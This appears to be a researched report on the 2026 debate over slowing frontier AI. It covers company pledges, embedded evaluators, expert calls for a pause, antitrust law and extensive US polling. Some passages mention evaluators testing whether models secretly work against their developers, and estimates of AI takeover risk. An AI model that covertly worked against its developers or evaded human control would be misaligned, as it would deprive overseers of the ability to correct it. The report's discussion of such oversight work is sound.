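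If critical capabilities are a year away at the current pace, delaying them by one year means halving the pace, and delaying them by two means cutting it to a third. If METR's central estimate is right, halving the pace would return Anthropic to roughly the speed it had in 2024 and 2025. That fits Amodei's remark that progress "will still seem fast".

Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Scher and colleagues put that lead at around six months, so coordination among American companies would gain about half a year, well short of Amodei's target. Gan assumes more generously that a follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but a delay of that length would only just reach the bottom of Amodei's range. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement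 with China or a longer lead over it.

### What the other companies promised and did

The replies came the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, Berkowitz reported. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also told employees the company was considering slowing development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was right but the details needed working through. Neither his post nor Musk's contained a specific commitment.

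On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House with President Trump, who opposes a slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, the companies made a second, weaker promise about evaluators, which they could keep without keeping the first.

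Anthropic has largely kept its own promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. METR's November assessment showed that such access could produce findings outsiders could not otherwise get, although Anthropic's redactions limited what readers could check.

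OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In its first assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

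These projects could find serious problems, but OpenAI has agreed to the starting subject of each one. An evaluator with an employee's access could follow up something nobody had thought to put in the contract. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects the company is retreating from the pledge and hopes the pilot will lead to more.

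There was no sign of common limits on the rate of progress. On 18 November Mowshowitz was still writing about collective action by the companies as a possibility. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out that month.

### The model OpenAI delayed

Gibson reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in the week of Amodei's essay to strengthen the safeguards and make sure the model met a critical cybersecurity threshold.

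No law forced OpenAI to do this, and its competitors were free to take the customers it gave up. The decision therefore suggests that safety concerns can hold up a release, but it is much weaker evidence that a company will slow its research. A new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November. A company can also keep using an unreleased model in its own research, which is where Amodei thinks the acceleration comes from.

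### Two calls for a pause

Other experts with long careers in AI companies want more than pacing. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay in TIME on 3 October, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and calls for a pause now. The estimate, which Irving does not claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI that Irving expects to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course.

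The Forecasting Research Institute's failed attempt to get worried experts and sceptics to agree supports Irving's view that more debate won't settle the matter in time. But a sceptic who puts the danger at a fraction of a percent could accept everything Irving writes about uncertainty and still prefer to continue developing AI. Irving's argument depends less on dates, since it assumes only that decisions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

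Paul Christiano's case depends heavily on timing. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview published on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and "significantly more" than 10 percent if companies went ahead at full speed.

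These numbers imply that Christiano is pessimistic about controlling superintelligence. He puts the risk of a takeover above 10 percent and the chance of superintelligence at one in three. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his estimates imply that superintelligence arriving that soon would lead to a takeover more than 30 percent of the time. According to Patel's summary, this is because he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Someone who shares his view of control but expects superintelligence in 2050 would consider the risk for the coming year negligible.

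Christiano argues for pausing now because of the risk of theft. He expects companies will need to slow down during an intelligence explosion, but a company that did so would lose its lead if China or anyone else could steal the models or the methods for building them. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Christiano thinks fixing this would take months at least, and possibly six to 12.

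Christiano's proposed pause is narrower than the one Irving wants, and it answers part of the objection about China. Amodei treats the American lead as a limit on how far companies can slow down. Christiano argues that the lead is worth little if a rival can copy the work, so a company that races ahead with poor security may not be extending it. The drawback of his proposal is that Chinese developers could continue their own research during the months American companies spent on security. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

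### Insiders as witnesses

People inside the companies see unreleased models, failed tests and the speed of their own research. They also have a lot of money at stake, and a warning that their product is becoming dangerously powerful might well encourage investors. ABC News notes that critics had dismissed earlier warnings as a way to create excitement about AI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for stock market listings that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November, less than ten weeks after the essay.

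A different charge is regulatory capture, in which an established company asks for rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. It argues that Amodei's earlier proposals, including government power to block models that fail independent safety tests, would restrict the open models that compete with Anthropic's. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

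Amodei mentions both charges in the essay and says that Anthropic had argued for regulation despite them. The best reply comes from people who had less to gain, because their warnings are hard to explain as only marketing. Coxon and Benton gave up jobs at a company about to go public, and neither was defending it. According to The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say that the companies can't be trusted on safety.

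They are not a random sample. Irving and Christiano have worked on AI risk for years, and people tend to choose that work because they are already worried. Employees who resign in alarm are also more likely to speak publicly than colleagues who think the company is doing fine. The July statement avoids some of this problem because more than a thousand current employees signed it, but they asked for the ability to slow down and did not say they expected a disaster.

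The companies' actions could reflect both concern about the danger and self-interest. Altman put off a listing, OpenAI delayed the Astra launch, and Amodei disclosed a training delay in November. These delays presumably cost money, and each is hard to explain as hype. But Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, with congressional elections 51 days away. The Straits Times column similarly argues that a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation. A company could therefore slow down out of self-interest and still be right about the danger. Regulatory capture is similar, since a rule can protect both the public and the companies that proposed it.

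Insiders' observations are easier to check than their predictions. METR's assessment, the best check on those observations so far, broadly supports them. Where METR disagreed with Anthropic about the July models, it thought the company might have understated how advanced they were. A company exaggerating for effect would be more likely to overstate it. Nobody can yet check predictions about what a swarm of agents will be able to do next summer, and seeing an unreleased model gives an insider only a few months' head start on that question.

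### Why a worried company keeps racing

Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because stopping would let less conscientious people take their place and continuing may mean taking part in enormous harm.

To illustrate the trap, suppose four companies are developing frontier AI, and each has an independent 3 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. If one stops, its customers, chips and researchers move to the other three, which then go faster and each have a 4 percent chance a year.

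| What the companies do | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|
| All four race, at 3 percent each | 11.5% |
| One stops, and the other three run 4 percent each | 11.5% |
| All four slow down, to 1 percent each | 3.9% |
| A careful company at 1 percent races against three at 3 percent | 9.6% |
| The careful company stops, and the other three run 4 percent each | 11.5% |

In the second row, stopping alone does not reduce the risk, although slowing down together would cut it by about two thirds. In the last two rows, a company that believes it is safer than its rivals increases the risk by stopping. Every company can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. The example also leaves out how one company's decision might influence the others, which is the effect Amodei hopes for when he writes of a "race to the top".

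Believing that superintelligence is close makes a slowdown seem urgent, but it can also make each company less willing to begin one. A six-month lead matters little if superintelligence is 25 years away, because the leader will probably change several times. If it is a year away, the company in front today may be the one that builds it, so a company that falls behind could lose any say in how it is built. Short timelines also leave less time to negotiate.

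Agreement would be easier if each company knew how worried the others were. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. The replies to Amodei's essay added to this common knowledge. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

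American competition law is an obstacle to the most direct way of slowing down, an agreement among AI companies. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise to train or release new models more slowly could look like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Common safety standards are easier to defend than a cap on progress, because courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition.

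ABC News reports that Amodei's plan could involve government waivers from antitrust law. Each company can invite in embedded evaluators on its own without a waiver, which may be one reason this step came first. Each company could also legally slow its own research, as Sacks dared them to do, but it would have no assurance that the others would follow.

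## What polls show about public support for slowing AI

A government could make all AI companies slow down together, and an elected government is more likely to try if voters want it to. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the share who support slowing or stopping it depends heavily on which options the poll offers.

### Five American polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, with margins of error from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

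| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, right pace 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of their research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
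| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep the current pace or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
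| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%, right pace 21%, too slowly 1% |

On the three questions about speed, 59 to 71 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast. The lowest figure comes from Fox News (2026), which asked about the use of AI rather than its development. A voter who dislikes chatbots in schools could answer "too quickly" without having an opinion on how fast companies should train new models. Fox also polled in January, before the summer's hacking incidents.

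Results also depend on whether people can say they are unsure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent said too slowly and 16 percent were not sure. In early May, YouGov (2026) reported 71 percent for "too fast", 27 percent for "about right" and 2 percent for "too slow", with nobody unsure. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later, "too quickly" fell to 65 percent, but 12 percent of respondents didn't choose any of the three answers about pace. Among people who did choose one, the share saying "too quickly" was 71 percent in the first YouGov poll, 74 percent in the second and 75 percent in Pew's. The six-point drop in May may therefore not reflect any change in opinion.

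The majority doesn't seem to depend on how pollsters find respondents. YouGov uses an online panel that anyone can join, which may attract people who are unusual in other ways. But AP-NORC found a similar majority with a panel that it recruits at random, according to Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Fox drew its sample from a national voter file. However, only 44 percent said AI was developing too fast in a Politico survey reported by Digital Today.

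### Why Quinnipiac and CBS got different answers

Quinnipiac found that 77 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to stop or slow down. About a week earlier, CBS had found that 55 percent did. Both polls offered four options, from stopping to speeding up.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent chose "slow down", compared with 43 percent in CBS's, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. The other 18 points of the 22-point gap in combined support for slowing or stopping come from the stop option, which 30 percent chose in Quinnipiac's poll and 12 percent in CBS's. Keeping the current pace was the choice of 14 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents and 37 percent of CBS's.

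Quinnipiac's wording may have moved some people from keeping the current pace to slowing down, and others from slowing down to stopping, which would leave the middle group about the same size. That is more likely than many people jumping straight from keeping the current pace to stopping because of a few words.

Quinnipiac's options to stop or slow down both apply only "until their safety can be evaluated". This makes them temporary and gives respondents a reason to choose them, while the options to continue or go faster give none. A respondent might feel that choosing to continue means skipping the safety evaluation. CBS asked whether companies should stop AI research and development, apparently permanently and for all purposes. Quinnipiac asked only about "powerful AI systems", so stopping would also have meant giving up less.

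The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from wording, because the polls also differed in timing and method. Quinnipiac started polling six days after CBS finished, during a month full of news about AI. CBS used YouGov's online panel, while Quinnipiac has traditionally interviewed people by telephone, and people may answer differently when talking to an interviewer.

A 2023 YouGov experiment gives some idea of how much these other differences can matter. Soon after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted the leaders' fears, and 69 percent supported it. To test whether this wording had influenced the answers, YouGov then randomly gave 1,000 other Americans one of three versions of the question.

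| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The technology leaders' fears (the original question) | 61% | 19% |
| Those fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

With only about 330 people per version, chance could easily explain these differences. But the original question, with identical wording, got 69 percent support in one YouGov poll and 61 percent in the next. The second poll was slightly later, sampled citizens instead of all adults and asked different questions beforehand. Two polls from the same company can therefore differ by eight points for reasons other than wording, and polls from two companies might differ by more. Still, the 22-point gap is so large that the safety condition probably explains a good part of it. A pollster could test this by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

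### Slowing, stopping and regulating

People who think AI is moving too fast may want companies to train new models more slowly. They may also want retraining for workers, rules for schools or more time to get used to AI. Most want the government to act. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77 percent of voters told Fox in May that federal action on AI rules was extremely or very urgent, though such rules could regulate AI without slowing it.

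AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to separating these preferences. In June the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels and made them choose between pairs of policies:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban by 66 percent to 21.
- A ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17.

The ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Three times as many voters supported it when the alternative was no regulation as when the alternative was mandatory standards. These answers are consistent, because most voters seem to rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But a campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters chose a ban, and an opponent could report from the same survey that 66 percent rejected one.

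The institute found the same pattern when it asked about banning local data centres. It kept the wording of the ban the same and changed only the alternative. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when it was one with safety standards and job protections.

The range of options also helps explain why support for stopping varies so much between pollsters. In early September, Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. The table compares that result with the others.

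| Proposal | Alternatives offered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Stop development (CBS/YouGov, 2026) | Slow down, keep the current pace, speed up | 12% |
| Temporary ban on stronger systems (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac, 2026) | Slow down until then, keep the current pace, move faster | 30% |
| Six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov, second poll, 2023) | Oppose the pause | 57–61% |
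| Temporary ban on stronger systems (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | No regulation | 63% |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Data for Progress, 2026) | Oppose the bill | 68% |

When polls offer a milder option, no more than 30 percent of people choose to stop AI development, but about 60 percent or more do when the only alternative is to oppose the proposal or leave AI unregulated. The proposals also differ, so the answer options can't explain the whole gap. Still, the pattern suggests that a large part of the apparent majority for a pause would be satisfied with less. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise concludes from its poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

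The line between standards and a pause is less clear than it appears from these figures. The institute's standards included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence. A government that strictly enforced this requirement might have to halt development. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which, taken literally, is a pause with a condition for ending it. But respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they see no alternative.

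Some people support every form of caution a pollster mentions. In a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. The shares total well over 100 percent, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. Their answers don't show which policy they would choose if they could have only one. The Data for Progress question has a similar problem, because a voter who liked the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both.

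### Democrats and Republicans

In each of these polls that published figures by party, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should stop or slow down. Quinnipiac didn't publish figures by party for its question.

| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| Economist/YouGov, early May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
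| Economist/YouGov, late May to 1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September (stop or slow down) | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 82% | 59% | 23 |

The gap between the parties was 10 points or less until June and more than 20 from September. In between, Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump rejected the idea and Democrats began to attack Trump's position in the midterm campaign. Voters may have followed their parties. Some of the change may come from sampling, since YouGov's October figures cover registered voters, who tend to be more partisan than other adults. Each party's figure also has a larger margin of error than the poll as a whole. But AP-NORC surveyed all adults and still found a 22-point gap.

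More than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC and YouGov that AI was moving too fast. Republican support fell below half only in the CBS poll, which asked what companies should do. Republicans may be more likely to think AI is moving too fast than to support slowing it down. However, 63 percent of Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported the Sanders–Casar bill, which goes much further than slowing AI down. Data for Progress published that result shortly before Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, so it's hard to know how many of those Republicans would give the same answer now.

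Democrats and Republicans differed little over rules that don't mention speed. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

The age pattern differs between polls. In YouGov's early May poll, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. In AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

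### What people would give up

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found similar interest in competing. In its June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. The share was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats.

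These ratings suggest that the argument about China, the main objection in Washington to a slowdown, matters less to the public than safety does. But respondents could call every goal very important, so the ratings don't show which one they would give up. Gallup found that Americans wanted both US advancement in AI and rules to keep it safe.

In a December 2025 Fox poll that asked registered voters to choose, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to AI development that would manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The question included the best argument for each option but did not mention the possible drawbacks of caution, so a voter could choose "careful" and assume that the US would stay ahead anyway. Careful development also doesn't have to be slow, so voters who chose it did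 not necessarily want to slow AI down.

Even a direct warning about losing the lead might not work as intended. In Pew's June survey, only 12 percent of Americans thought the US was more advanced than China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead. Many people therefore don't believe there is an American lead to lose. Some of them might conclude that the US would lose little by slowing down, and others that slowing down would be too risky.

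Several other polls mention slower progress as the price of safety:

- In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 percent preferred rapid advances, as The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports.
- Demand Progress, an advocacy group, cites a Gallup finding that 80 percent want the government to put safety first even if development slows.
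- The group's own poll found that 57 percent wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress.

The majority who already think AI is moving too fast would not see slower progress as much of a sacrifice. These questions show that people value safety above speed, but not whether they would accept a real loss, such as a weaker economy or a later cure for a disease.

YouGov's 2023 experiment is a better test because it changed only the information respondents received. One version told them that critics believed the letter threatened AI research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support for the pause was 60 percent with that warning and 61 percent without it. But the warning was vague, and the pause would have lasted only six months.

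A warning that slowing AI could mean losing medical advances might have more effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 57 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16 percent a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. None of the questions above asked people to weigh a slowdown against losing those advances.

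### Opinion since 2023

Americans have become more negative about AI over the past two years, but not on every measure. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025.

Fear of extinction has fluctuated rather than risen. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share fell to 37 percent by March 2025, then rose to 43 percent by June. The high figure in 2023 may partly reflect publicity around the pause letter. Trust in companies' use of AI has also fluctuated. Gallup (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still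 somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Demand for AI regulation was already high and has grown slightly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. The Annenberg centre interviewed mostly the same people in early 2026 and again in the summer. The share who said the government had regulated AI too little rose from 65 to 68 percent, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

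The 2026 polls show no clear increase in complaints about the speed of AI development either. The share who complained was 63 percent in Pew's February poll and 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll, which followed the hacking incidents and Amodei's essay. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them could miss a moderate rise or fall. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority already said in March that AI was developing faster than they expected.

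Support for a pause was also high before AI became very capable. Between 57 and 69 percent of Americans supported one in 2023, and 68 percent supported the Sanders–Casar bill in 2026. The similar numbers suggest that public support for a pause doesn't change much as AI becomes more capable, though they don't prove it because the proposals were different.

### Other countries

Americans seem more hostile to AI than people in continental Europe. Social Europe describes a survey of nine countries in which 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35 percent in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 percent of respondents were neutral or didn't know when asked about AI's merits. According to Social Europe, people in the countries surveyed want rules for AI but not bans, much like Americans in the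 AI Policy Institute's survey.

Concern about AI isn't limited to rich countries. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. The survey doesn't measure support for slowing AI, because people can also be concerned about AI if they want more of it or fear being left behind. It also didn't cover China.

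## How the public forms its view of AI progress

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but the typical American expects it to develop more slowly than experts do. In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Many people who want AI to slow down therefore probably have reasons other than expecting superintelligence within a year or two.

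### The gap in expectations

The three groups nearly agreed about the rest of 2026. The public's median for the end of the year was three hours. Together with its date of 2037 for eight hours, this implies that getting from three hours to eight would take at least ten years, or at least seven years per doubling, compared with the four to seven months that METR has measured. Few respondents probably did this calculation, but their answers suggest that many people expect AI to stay roughly as it is now.

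The public also changed its mind much less than experts or superforecasters did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by only 0.07 on LEAP's ten-level scale.

Anthropic found a similar gap between the public and its own staff. For *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the company asked both groups mostly the same questions in August. The samples were 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel and 1,334 employees, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

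| Question | US public | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will do eight-hour software tasks at 80% success (LEAP, median) | 2037 | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive (LEAP) | 42% | Experts 57.5%, superforecasters 69.8% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Anthropic) | 39% | Anthropic staff 91% |
| Share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 (Anthropic, mean) | 28% | Anthropic staff 75% |
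| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (Anthropic, median) | 5.4% | Anthropic staff 17.1% |

Anthropic calculated the growth rates by putting each person's answers into an economic model, so they are not respondents' own forecasts. The 39 percent leaves out people who said they didn't know, an option that 12 to 21 percent chose, depending on the question. When they are included, 31 to 34 percent of the adults asked said AI would be capable of such a discovery. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

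The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, so most of the gap concerns how fast it will improve. Sacher and colleagues also found that staff get more out of the same technology. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of other Americans. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Someone who sees that every day may find it easy to imagine AI doing most of their job.

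Selection could explain the gap just as well. People who expect little of AI don't usually apply to Anthropic, and those who work there may gain financially if AI succeeds. A single survey can't separate these effects from the effect of experience.

The public has sometimes expected advanced AI sooner than experts have. In a pilot study described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans gave a 44 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 62 percent by 2037, earlier than AI experts expected at the time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) found that the median American in 2023 expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. AI researchers surveyed that year gave 2047 as the date for machines that could do every task.

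Differences in question wording probably explain much of this reversal. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which discusses the 2023 results, warns that the public has no agreed definition of terms like AGI. A person impressed by ChatGPT could reasonably have thought that AGI was close. LEAP's question specifies a kind of work and a required success rate, which may make people think harder about what AI still gets wrong. The public may not have a settled timeline, so the answers people give partly depend on how the question is worded.

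### Using AI and worrying about work

More Americans now use AI, but their level of concern about it has hardly changed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. In June 2025, 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a year later 52 percent were (Pew Research Center, 2026).

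People who use AI often worry less about jobs. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic found that 54 percent of those who used AI daily at work feared job losses, compared with 70 percent of non-users. But daily users may have been more hopeful to begin with, or have jobs where AI mostly helps. In a survey of American workers, Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found that 46 percent of those with a college degree expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education.

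Other research by Anthropic, on users of its own models, found the opposite pattern among people whose work AI can do. Those in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. A general question about "AI use" does not separate the experience of using a tool from that of being replaceable by it.

Everyday use is also a poor guide to the rate of progress. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite emails may notice little difference between two models, even if the newer one can do research mathematics that the older one couldn't.

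Many people worry about AI's effect on work, but mostly on other people's jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs. Two-thirds of the workers in Groundwork Collaborative's survey expected it to make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure. Yet only 10 percent of those earning less than $50,000 a year, and 5 percent of high earners, expected it to replace their own job.

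Many people also doubt that they will share in the gains. About half the workers thought that business owners and executives would get most or all of the benefit, and 6 percent thought workers would. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, people expected AI to speed up economic growth without creating jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). A person can believe all this and still think that AI will improve slowly, because a modest improvement in software that mainly benefits employers would be enough to produce these outcomes.

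### Breakthroughs and incidents

Spectacular news seems to change what people think AI will be able to do. Park notes that the polling firm repeated Anthropic's questions with 7,613 adults on 17–24 September. In the weeks between the two polls, OpenAI announced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and Amodei called for a slowdown. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 percent.

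With samples this large, a five-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, it was the largest change on any question, and the largest of many changes is usually partly due to chance. The growth rate implied by the median person's answers rose only from 5.4 to 5.6 percent. People may have become more impressed by AI's scientific ability without expecting it to affect their own lives any sooner.

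*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has recruited 11 Americans a day from an online panel since 18 April 2024. It asks how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. Average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30, when respondents still leaned slightly towards further development.

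Two straight lines fitted to the data show support rising by 0.41 points a year until about 18 April 2025, give or take about five weeks, and then falling by 0.98 points a year. The *AI 2027* scenario came out that month, but nothing in the data connects the decline to it or to any other event. Fitting two lines also produces a single turning point even if opinion changed gradually. Jones calls this part of the analysis speculative.

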